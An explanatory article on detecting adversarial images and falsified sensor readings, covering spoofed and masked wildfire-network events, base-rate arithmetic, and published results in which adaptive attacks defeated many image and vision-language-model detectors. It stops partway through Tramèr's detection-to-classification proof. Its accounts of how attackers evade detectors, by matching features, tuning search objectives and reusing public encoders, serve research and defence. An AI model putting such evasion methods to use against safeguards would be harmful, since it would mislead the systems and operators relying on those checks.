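# Detecting adversarial images and spoofed sensor data, and why detection is hard

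## Altered images, spoofed events and masked events

Adversarial input detection is the task of deciding whether somebody altered an input, such as a photograph, a web page or a temperature reading, to mislead the system that acts on it. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's camera misread it, and false heat readings from three sensors can lead a fire service to send a crew to an empty hillside. A detector is a test that either accepts an input or flags it as altered before the system acts on it. Detectors often do well in their first trials but badly against an attacker who knows about them, and much of the research is about why.

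Research on images and research on sensor networks developed mostly separately and use different terms for similar things. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary for machine learning. It uses the term "evasion attack" for an attack on the inputs of a trained model. Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, is a separate subject.

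### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier's input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. A neural network turns those numbers into a probability for every class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner write F(x)ᵢ for the probability that the network gives to class i for input x, so the label is C(x) = arg maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ. One of their test cases is MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their network labels 99.4% of such digits correctly.

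That accuracy is for unaltered digits. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make the model give a wrong output. Carlini and Wagner define it relative to a natural input x, meaning one that nobody made with ill intent, whose label is l. A second input x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and the model's label for it, C(x′), is not l. In the targeted version, the attacker picks a wrong label t and needs C(x′) = t, for example so that the model classifies a 7 as a 2. An attacker with full access to the network can find such an image by optimisation, repeatedly changing the pixels a little to raise the wrong label's score, with a penalty for moving away from the original.

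"Close" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make to an input, and it depends on how one measures distance. Two measures cover most of the literature:

- the maximum change, ℓ∞: ‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|
- the Euclidean distance, ℓ2: ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

An attack stays within budget when the chosen distance is at most ε. Against their undefended digit classifier, Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 distance of 2.05. On a brightness scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, spreading that distance evenly over all 784 pixels changes each pixel by 2.05/28, or about 0.07, which is a faint grey haze. Turning four black pixels fully white gives nearly the same ℓ2 distance, since √4 = 2. But the ℓ∞ distance is 0.07 for the haze and 1 for the four pixels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 would allow only the haze.

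A classifier that stays correct for every change within the budget is robust, but only for that ε and that distance. The budget stands in for a requirement that is harder to write down, which is that a person would still give the picture its old label. Attackers outside the laboratory have no reason to stay within the budget. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which passed any page it was unsure of to human analysts. Among 4,600 such uncertain samples, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing minimal perturbations. The stickers on the stop sign are similar in that anyone can see them, but hardly anyone would think they change what the sign means.

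Rejecting an input means giving it no label, so something else must decide. In the phishing system, an analyst decides. Some detectors are separate programs that run alongside a classifier, and others are built into the classifier as an extra possible output.

### A wildfire network

A wireless sensor network is a set of small computers, called sensor nodes, scattered over an area to measure something physical such as temperature or humidity. The nodes pass their data to a base station, which connects the network to the outside world (Steiner, 2019, *Monitoring the Health and Integrity of Wireless Sensor Networks*). A typical use is monitoring forest fires. These networks usually stand in terrain that people cannot easily reach (Jan, Nanda and colleagues, *A Sybil Attack Detection Scheme for a Forest Wildfire Monitoring Application*), which makes them hard to guard. The nodes are often unattended,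 an intruder can physically get at them, and the radio link is difficult to secure (Illiano, Muñoz-González and Lupu, *Don’t fool me!*).

Suppose 25 nodes stand on a hillside and each sends a temperature every ten minutes. The base station's event rule is to declare a fire when at least three neighbouring nodes report more than 60 °C. These numbers are invented, and real rules are more elaborate. On an ordinary summer afternoon, every node reports about 30 °C. An attacker has taken over three neighbouring nodes and controls what they report, which makes them compromised sensors.

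When there is no fire, the attacker has the three nodes report 64, 67 and 71 °C. The base station declares a fire and a crew drives out. This is a spoofed event, an event that falsified measurements indicate but that did not happen. On another day, a real fire reaches five nodes, including the attacker's three. The two honest nodes report more than 70 °C, but the three compromised nodes keep reporting 31 °C. Only two readings are above the threshold, so the base station does not declare a fire. This is a masked event, a real event hidden by falsified measurements.

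An attacker might fake a fire, an intruder or a heart attack to trigger an unnecessary response, or might conceal a real one (Illiano and Lupu, 2015, *Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Event Detection Wireless Sensor Networks*). López-Valcarce and Romero (2017), in *Defending Surveillance Sensor Networks Against Data-Injection Attacks via Trusted Nodes*, found that false data from compromised sensors can reduce a surveillance network's probability of detection to as low a level as the attacker wants.

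One compromised node could not have spoofed the fire, because the rule requires three. Three nodes sending arbitrary high values would have met the rule, but readings of 61, 140 and 75 °C side by side would have looked odd, because a hillside does not heat up that way. The attack works better when the compromised sensors collude, reporting values chosen to agree with one another. *Ensuring the resilience of wireless sensor networks to malicious data injections* (Illiano, 2018) explains that spoofing and masking are hard to detect because they depict plausible behaviour. Detection is even harder when several sensors' reports are consistent. In Steiner's model, compromised nodes can also overhear what the honest ones transmit and adjust their own false values to fit, and if they do this well enough, they leave no inconsistency for a detector to find.

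Steiner assumes that the attacker controls only some of the nodes, because each one takes effort to compromise. The nodes may be of different generations, and some are physically hard to reach. Most methods for detecting false data need a similar assumption, since an attacker who controlled all 25 nodes could send readings consistent with any hillside.

### Anomalies, faults and honest surprises

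On the day of the masked fire, 23 of the 25 nodes report about 30 °C and two report more than 70 °C. The two high readings are accurate, while three of the readings near 30 °C are malicious. Anyone who looked only at the numbers would suspect the two accurate nodes and overlook the three malicious readings, which resemble the rest of the majority.

An anomaly is an input that looks different from what past or neighbouring data would lead one to expect, whereas an altered input is one that somebody changed to mislead. A detector usually has access only to an input's appearance and has to infer whether somebody altered it, but several innocent causes can produce the same appearance.

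A fault is a malfunction that nobody intended. A thermometer drifts or sticks at one value, or a failing battery garbles its output. Faults can be hard to tell from attacks, as an example in a separate NIST report on industrial control systems shows. If an operator opens the intake valve of a water tank and the sensor shows no rise in the level, the cause could be an attack or a broken device. An attacker can exploit this ambiguity. Illiano and Lupu (2015) report in their survey, *Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Wireless Sensor Networks*, that several compromised sensors together can imitate failures as well as events. An operator who mistakes such an attack for a series of hardware failures will send a technician to repair the sensors instead of having the attack investigated.

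Rare real events are an even bigger problem, because the network exists to detect them. A real fire produces large, sudden differences between the readings of neighbouring nodes, and Illiano and colleagues observe that such differences make it harder to tell genuine measurements from malicious ones, especially when several events happen at once. A detector that flagged every sudden rise in temperature as malicious would reject real fires along with spoofed ones.

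Machine-learning researchers call input that is unlike the training data out-of-distribution. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines this as data from a different time than the training data, possibly from different conditions or a different environment. If engineers tuned the wildfire detector on one summer's readings, the first hard frost would be out-of-distribution. Every node would report readings unlike any the detector had been tuned on, even with no fault or attacker. Most adversarial images, by contrast, look to a person like ordinary members of their original class.

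The boundary of "altered" is a little unclear, because an attacker can alter an input without modifying the device that records it. Steiner mentions an attacker who lights a match next to a sensor. The node's software is intact and its temperature reading is correct for the surrounding air, but the attacker has deliberately caused a false report of a fire on the hillside. Stickers on a stop sign work the same way, since the camera accurately records a sign that somebody has tampered with. Both inputs count as altered because the attacker controls what the system receives. A check only for modified software would miss both attacks.

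### What the attacker knows

How hard detection is depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner test every detector against attackers at three levels:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, and sets out only to fool the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which kind of detector is in use and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and hope that the result carries over.
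- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, down to the detector's internal parameters, and looks for an input that fools the classifier and passes the detector at once.

These levels do not correspond to the more familiar terms white-box, gray-box and black-box, which Vassilev and colleagues define by how much the attacker knows about the whole machine-learning system, from full knowledge to little or none beyond the answers it returns. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker may know the classifier completely and is ignorant only of the detector. Readers can easily take "zero knowledge" to mean a weak attacker in general, which makes a detector's first good results seem more or less impressive than they are, depending on the attack.

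In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Under the NIST taxonomy, a defence should be judged by how well it withstands adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences tested only against weak attackers, and stronger attacks have then broken them. It is reasonable to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, since a detector that relies on secrecy fails once somebody buys the same product or reads the paper that describes it. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the detectors they examined with attacks aimed specifically at them.

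An attacker's knowledge also matters in a sensor network, where it includes the event rule and the readings of the honest nodes. According to Illiano, Lupu and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Resilience Gains from Anomaly Detection for Event Integrity*, earlier studies had tested anomaly detection only against arbitrary false data. They used the sensor-network counterpart of an adaptive attack, an algorithm that searches for the damaging false measurements most likely to go undetected, and ran it on a wildfire monitoring network.

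### True alarms and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a detector performs on a given set of inputs. The true positive rate is the share of altered inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs it flags. Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

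Neither rate tells an operator how likely it is that a particular alarm is real. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Take a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 95. They also contain 999,900 honest inputs, of which it flags 1%, or 9,999. The operator sees 10,094 alarms and 95 of them are real:

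95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms from this seemingly excellent detector are real. Catching every attack would barely help, since 100 real alarms among 10,099 is still under 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 legitimate inputs. Vassilev and colleagues list the need for very low rates of both false positives and false negatives among the difficulties of using machine learning for anomaly detection in cybersecurity. On the hillside, 25 nodes that report every ten minutes send 3,600 readings a day, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 36 false alarms a day if the detector judged each reading separately.

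An alarm from such a detector still raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.94%, a factor of 94. That is a good reason to take an easy next step, such as taking a second photograph or asking the node for another reading, but a poor reason to send out a fire crew.

The arithmetic also assumes that attacks arrive at random and at a steady rate. But attackers choose when to attack, so a network may go years without an attack and then face several in one afternoon. The 95% figure is even less reliable, because it comes from testing the detector on known attacks and holds for attacks like those. Someone who knows the detector will look for an input among the 5% it misses, or for a kind of attack the tester never tried.

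## Statistical traces in images, and attackers who know the detector

Most image detectors depend on the hypothesis that an adversarial example has statistically unusual pixel values, even though it may look ordinary to a person. This is plausible because natural pictures take up a tiny, highly structured part of the space of possible images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, has 784 brightness values, and almost any random choice of those values looks like television static. Researchers often picture the part containing natural images as a manifold, a thin curved surface inside a space with many more dimensions. An attacker's changes exploit a classifier's weaknesses and need not keep the image on that surface. If they move it off, a statistic that measures distance from the surface should reveal the attack.

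### What the detectors measure

The most direct approach is to generate many adversarial examples, mix them with natural images and train a second neural network to tell the two apart. Gong and colleagues did this with a stand-alone network that takes the pixels as input. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier itself with one extra label, "adversarial", so a digit classifier has eleven possible outputs. Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to the classifier's inner layers. A neural network processes an image in stages, called layers, and each layer outputs numbers called activations or features. The later layers capture more of what the picture is about, so a trace might be easier to find there than in the pixels.

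Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a set of images by the directions in which they vary most. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation, so the last components account for almost none of it. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that adversarial examples put unusual weight on these late components. Bhagoji and colleagues discarded the late components and trained a classifier on the first few, so that changes confined to the late components could not affect its output. Li and Li applied PCA to the activations of each layer and passed the results through a chain of simple classifiers, accepting an image only if every classifier accepted it.

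A two-sample test compares whole sets of images. Grosse and colleagues used one called maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets are. The tester shuffles the images between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the original division gives a larger distance than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the two sets probably came from different sources. Even when this works, it can only show that a batch contains attacks, so it is little use to a car that has to judge one stop sign.

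Feinman and colleagues measured how crowded an image's neighbourhood is. Suppose the classifier gives image x the label t. Write X_t for the training images with that label and h(x) for the activations in the last hidden layer. The kernel density estimate is

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ_{s ∈ X_t} exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

where σ controls how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. An image that the classifier labels as a 2, but whose activations lie far from those of the training 2s, gets a low density, and the detector flags it.

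The same group also proposed a test of uncertainty. Dropout is a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. The detector runs the image through the network L times with different random selections, obtains the class probabilities F_r(x) from each run, and calculates

U(x) = (1/L) Σ_r ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ_r F_r(x)‖²

This is the variance of the outputs, summed over the classes. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half of the runs give the digit 7 a probability of 1 and the other half give 2 a probability of 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. The hope is that the network classifies a natural 7 as a 7 whichever units are missing, while its output for an adversarial image varies from run to run. Li and Li's second, simpler proposal was to blur the image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, in the hope of removing a finely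 tuned perturbation.

Two other measures are common in current detectors. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates in how many directions the data spread out around a point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in about four times as many neighbours. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image's features and those of its k nearest clean neighbours:

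LID = ( −(1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ / r_max) )⁻¹

An image that has left the surface should have a higher value, because its neighbours no longer lie along a few directions.

The other measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of a feature vector z from the average of the clean ones, in units of their usual spread:

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the clean feature vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A vector 5 units from the mean along the first feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5. A vector 0.5 units from the mean along the second has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, although its Euclidean distance is ten times smaller. The measure is therefore sensitive to small movements in directions where natural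 images hardly vary, which is where the hypothesis predicts a trace.

### Ten detectors from seven papers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. They used the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of objects, each 32 by 32 pixels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was right 91.5% of the time. They judged a detector largely by how much more an attacker had to distort an image, on average, to get past the detector as well as fool the classifier.

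In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner assumed a defender willing to reject half of all natural images, and still aimed for altered images that the detector would flag no more often than chance. In practice, a defender would need a false positive rate well below 1%, which makes a real attacker's job easier.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
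| Extra "adversarial" label (Grosse and colleagues) | Flags 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% at a 40% false positive rate | Distortion rises 10% on MNIST, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
| Network on the pixels (Gong and colleagues) | Flags 98% on MNIST; same weakness on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.31; under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | Flags 81% at a 28% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 | Distortion rises 34%, still invisible |
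| PCA on the pixels (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Works on MNIST; no detectable difference on CIFAR-10 | No protection |
| Fewer components (Bhagoji and colleagues) | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary network |
| PCA on inner layers (Li and Li) | First stage flags 62% at a 37% false positive rate on MNIST | Already ineffective |
| Two-sample test (Grosse and colleagues) | Misses sets of 100 images, and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Already ineffective |
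| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | Flags 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.68; about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring (Li and Li) | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase |

The middle column shows a result that is in some ways more surprising. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their makers had believed, even though the attacker made no attempt to evade them and only the type of attack had changed. Several of the original papers had relied on the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step. Its inventors devised it to demonstrate a property of neural networks, not to produce good attacks. Metzen's detector caught 99% of simple attacks like this one. Against a stronger,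 iterative attack it caught 81%, and reaching that rate meant flagging more than a quarter of natural images.

Dropout uncertainty held up best. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed, and the detector still flagged 60% of the altered images. They then looked for images that would fool many randomly thinned versions of the network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. The successful attack needed a distortion of 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it needed about 1.1, which is roughly five times the usual figure but still invisible. Evading kernel density detection took slightly more distortion than evading dropout on MNIST, but kernel density gave no protection on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction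 for later work.

Even after a fivefold increase, the distortion is invisible because the change to each brightness value is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of these values. Spread evenly over all of them, a distance of 1.1 changes each value by 1.1/√3072, or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before adding Metzen's detector, Carlini and Wagner needed a distortion of 0.169, or about 0.003 per value, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A detector can therefore force an attacker to use much more distortion without making the changes noticeable to a person.

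Carlini and Wagner had to write their own versions of seven of the ten detectors because the makers had not released their code. A poor reconstruction could make a detector look worse than it was. But for several of the detectors, they reproduced the good results against simple attacks, which suggests that those versions worked as intended.

### Why the traces disappeared

A detector computes a suspicion score from an image, much as a classifier computes class scores. An attacker who can calculate both can search for an image with a wrong label and a low suspicion score, in the same way they would search for a wrong label alone. The extra requirement rules out some images, but plenty usually remain because the attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values.

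The blurring defence is the clearest case, because the first layer of many image classifiers already averages neighbouring pixels. Adding a blur before the classifier therefore only makes it slightly deeper. An attack on the combination needed no more distortion than an attack on the original classifier. Much the same applies to a classifier with an eleventh label or a second network beside it. Adversarial examples can fool one network, so it is not surprising that they can also fool a second. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors made from additional neural networks were the least effective.

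Some of the traces came from the dataset. Each MNIST digit is centred in a larger frame, so the border pixels of an unmodified image are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 principal components consist mostly of those border pixels. A standard attack makes tiny changes everywhere, including the border, and PCA picks this up. The effect that Hendrycks and Gimpel found was real, but it showed that the attack had changed the blank border around the digit. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, because its photographs have no blank border.

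Bhagoji's results depended on which network was used as the baseline. Using PCA to keep only the first 25 components made one type of network nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784, but that type was unusually easy to fool to begin with. A standard convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, did better without any defence, and adding PCA did not improve it.

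The density results on CIFAR-10 fit the original hypothesis least well. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had a higher density than the natural image it came from, so by this measure it was the more typical of the two. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from natural images, but they did not show that none could exist.

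### Re-tests in 2020 and 2021

Researchers responded by running adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of new defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors, and got past all thirteen. They had chosen these defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general, but it does show that a defence can be tested with adaptive attacks, pass peer review and still be weak.

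One detector, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how much the class scores shift. It works on common attacks because they go to one of two extremes. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image right beside the boundary between two classes, where a little noise moves it back across. An attack that pushes as far as the budget allows leaves the classifier abnormally confident. Natural images usually fall between these extremes, and an attacker who knows this can make an adversarial image that does too. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that reduced the rate to 0%. This is below the detector's false positive rate, so the detector was more likely to flag an ordinary photograph than an attack.

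In that attack, Tramèr and colleagues made the altered image's internal numbers, or features, resemble those of a natural image from another class. Any statistic calculated from those features then also looks natural. Density, LID and Mahalanobis distance are all calculated from features, so the argument applies to them in principle, although none of those detectors was among the thirteen. The argument assumes that the attacker can get close enough to the other image's features within the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues note that this is hard when the classifier has had adversarial training, which is training on deliberately altered images with their correct labels.

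A detector by Yin and colleagues relied on training of that kind, and it was the one Tramèr and colleagues had expected to survive. It uses a separate detector for each class, trained against worst-case alterations. Their attack cut one version's accuracy from 30% to 11% and another's from 55% to 37%, both at a false positive rate of 5%. Searching longer, with more restarts, lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so they think the remaining protection is real. But a classifier with adversarial training and no detector does better than 37%. The sturdiest detector here owed its strength to robust training, which fits a later proof that detecting such inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

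*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for why detector makers' own adaptive tests are too favourable. An attack on a detector has two goals, and the usual method adds them together with a fixed weight. If the weight is slightly off, the search keeps working on a goal it has already met and uses up the perturbation budget before it meets the other, so the attack fails and the detector looks strong. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, and they developed a search that largely avoids it.

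They tried it on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants deliberate weak spots in the classifier during training, so that attacks drift towards them and leave a recognisable pattern of activations.
- Dense layer analysis trains a second network on activations.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a twin that receives a transformed version of the image.
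- The steganalysis detector borrows from the search for messages hidden in pictures, and examines how neighbouring pixels differ.

The table gives attack success when each pixel value can change by at most 0.01. It shows the better result from their two attacks, except for the steganalysis detector, where they ran only one.

| Detector | Attack success that its makers reported | Re-test, 5% false positives | Re-test, 50% false positives |
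|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% |

With the more usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), the attack succeeded every time against all four detectors at the 5% setting. The right-hand column is for a defender who rejects half of all legitimate images, and the attack still succeeded between 44% and 93% of the time. Success in these tests meant getting one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than getting any wrong label.

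The honeypot and dense-layer results are the most reliable, because Bryniarski and colleagues used the makers' own trained models and sent the altered images to the makers, who confirmed them. The steganalysis result is weaker because the team rewrote that detector, replaced its final classifier with a small neural network, and left out a more elaborate set of pixel statistics that its makers had also proposed.

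### Detectors for vision-language models

Recent work has moved on to vision-language models, which handle images and text together. CLIP, the best-known example, turns images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings, and is trained to place the embeddings of matching images and phrases close together. To classify an image, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Much of the detection research applies the older statistics to these embeddings.

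Hasanebrahimi and colleagues calculate LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and the average distance to the nearest neighbours. They report results as AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen natural one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. On one version of CLIP, all four measures scored above 96% against ordinary attacks on all five image datasets.

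They also present a supporting theorem, which shows that an adversarial embedding lies further, on average, from random clean embeddings than its natural counterpart does. But the theorem assumes that the adversarial embedding is already well away from the surface where clean embeddings lie. They justify that assumption by modelling an attacker who maximises the departure from clean data, whereas someone trying to evade the detector would minimise it.

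Their own adaptive tests support this. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour score fell from above 96% to between 51% and 68% when the attack took the detector into account, both for attacks on the image embedding and for joint attacks on image and text. LID on one version of CLIP fell from 99% to 32%, which means that the detector scored altered images as less suspicious than natural ones. LID did much better on COCO, a larger captioned set, where it stayed between 84% and 95%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the method as robust, which is hard to reconcile with the Flickr30k figures. They report that it also withstood a selective attack of the kind that Bryniarski and colleagues introduced.

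Even the good figures need care. In several LID tests, the detector did better against the informed attack than against the ordinary one, with its score rising from 74% to 90% for one model. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so knowing more should never make their attack less effective. The smaller reference batch used in the informed-attack tests on that model may explain some of the difference. But Tramèr and colleagues treat an informed attack that barely improves on an ordinary one as a warning that the attack does not suit the defence, and in these tests the informed attack did worse.

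In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare an image with 70 general phrases in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarise the pattern of similarities in 43 numbers. These include how concentrated the responses are, how far they depart from those of clean images, and how much they shift when the image is slightly moved or blurred. A small network uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. In standard tests the AUC ranged from 91% to nearly 100%. A detector trained on one type of attack still scored at least 90% on four others, which is better evidence that it can detect unfamiliar attacks than success on the training attack alone.

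Their results also suggest that standard attacks are not a very demanding test of a detector. On one of the three datasets, a far simpler detector that uses only the model's confidence in its top label outperformed the 43-number profile in six of fifteen combinations of model and attack.

When the attack took the detector into account, the average AUC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of object photographs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis, density and LID detectors the same way, and they averaged between 64.8% and 75.2%. So the profile seems to contain some information that the older measures lack. Its usefulness against a determined attacker is less certain, because the paper describes the adaptive attack only briefly, and a weak search would inflate the scores of all five detectors. Even an AUC of about 80% would be poor for practical use,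 because an operator who needs few false alarms would have to set the threshold so high that many attacks got through.

*VALD* (2026) is a multi-stage detector for models that answer questions about images or describe them. Its published evaluation uses three existing attacks on systems such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, one of which includes cropping to get past common defences. All three attacks predate VALD, so the results show only how well it works against attackers who do not know it is in use.

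The figures for adaptive attacks on the other two detectors come from their own developers. The honeypot defence's developers had also published an attack success rate, of 2%.

### Attackers who know less

Makers of detectors can reasonably reply that perfect knowledge of the detector is a laboratory assumption. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter probably has no copy of the filter, may not know that a detector exists, and may give up after a few attempts. A detector that stops such people is worth having even if an expert with the source code could beat it.

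The evidence for this is mixed. The closest test is Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker, who alters images to fool a substitute and then tries them on the real system. Against the digit classifier with the extra "adversarial" label, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as against a classifier with no detector. Images made to evade a substitute for Metzen's detector worked 84% of the time, or 98% with 28% more distortion. For the density detector, 5% of the training data was enough for an equally good attack. Against dropout uncertainty, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion.

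Hiding the classifier did force attackers to distort images more. On MNIST, the average distortion was 2.05 for an attacker who could inspect an undefended classifier and 5.1 for one who had only a substitute. Adding the extra-label detector raised the second figure only to 5.3, so nearly all of the protection came from hiding the classifier.

Those tests also gave the attacker a training set as large and as good as the defender's and, where the detector was a separate program, the real classifier. An outsider attacking a commercial system may have neither. Tramèr and colleagues observe that attacks of this kind need a substitute model very similar to the target, and that even the best typically succeed less than half of the time. This supports the defenders' reply, at least where the underlying model is private.

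Many vision-language systems share the same few openly available image encoders, the components that turn a picture into an embedding. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models (2026)* argues that an attacker can prepare images on an open model and use them against any system with the same encoder. The attacker needs no inside information, because the public encoder is an exact copy of the part that matters most for the attack.

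Defenders cannot assume that an attacker who knows nothing about the detector will use a weak attack, because attack software is easy to download. The six detectors that did poorly in Carlini and Wagner's first round lost to an attacker who knew nothing about them but had better software than their designers had tested against.

Some real attackers do not use such software at all. The people behind the altered phishing pages described earlier cropped, masked and blurred their images, which showed no sign of a calculated perturbation. These attackers closely match the uninformed opponent that defenders assume. But the detection scores in this section come mostly from tests on small, calculated changes, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector would catch a cropped logo.

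An attacker who doesn't know the detector can also succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting past both the classifier and the detector, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But submitting all ten leaves a query history that the defender can examine.

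## The argument that detection is nearly as hard as classification

The failures of particular detectors don't rule out a better one. But Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that robust detection and robust classification are closer in difficulty than they seem. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a picture, while a robust classifier has to work out what the picture showed before the attack. Tramèr shows how to turn any detector that withstands changes of size ε into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, although running the classifier would take an impractical amount of computation.

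Tramèr introduces the result with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. One team reports a classifier that is right 90% of the time under any change of up to 4/255 per brightness value. Another reports 90% under changes of up to 8/255, but its classifier may reject altered images instead of labelling them. Researchers would doubt the first claim immediately, because the best classifier at the time achieved about 79%. The second is harder to judge, because few detectors have survived long enough to provide a comparison. By Tramèr's theorem, the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

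### What counts as an error

Tramèr treats the detector and the classifier as one function f, which gives each input either a class or ⊥, the symbol for rejection. Let x be a natural input with true label y, and let d be the chosen distance. The robust error of an ordinary classifier is the probability, over natural inputs, that at least one change within the budget makes it wrong:

R(ε) = Pr[ f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

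For a function that may reject, the robust error is

R_det(ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

In both cases, robust accuracy is one minus the error. A detector fails on a natural image if it rejects or mislabels the unaltered image, or if it accepts some altered version of it but gives that version the wrong label. If rejecting unaltered images didn't count as an error, a detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

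This is a much stricter measure than a true positive rate on known attacks. But it doesn't penalize the detector for rejecting an altered image, however slight the change.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's classifier handles an input x̂ in three steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
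3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the detector makes neither kind of error on a natural input x with label y. This means that it accepts x as y, and accepts no input within distance ε of x under any other label. Now suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away.

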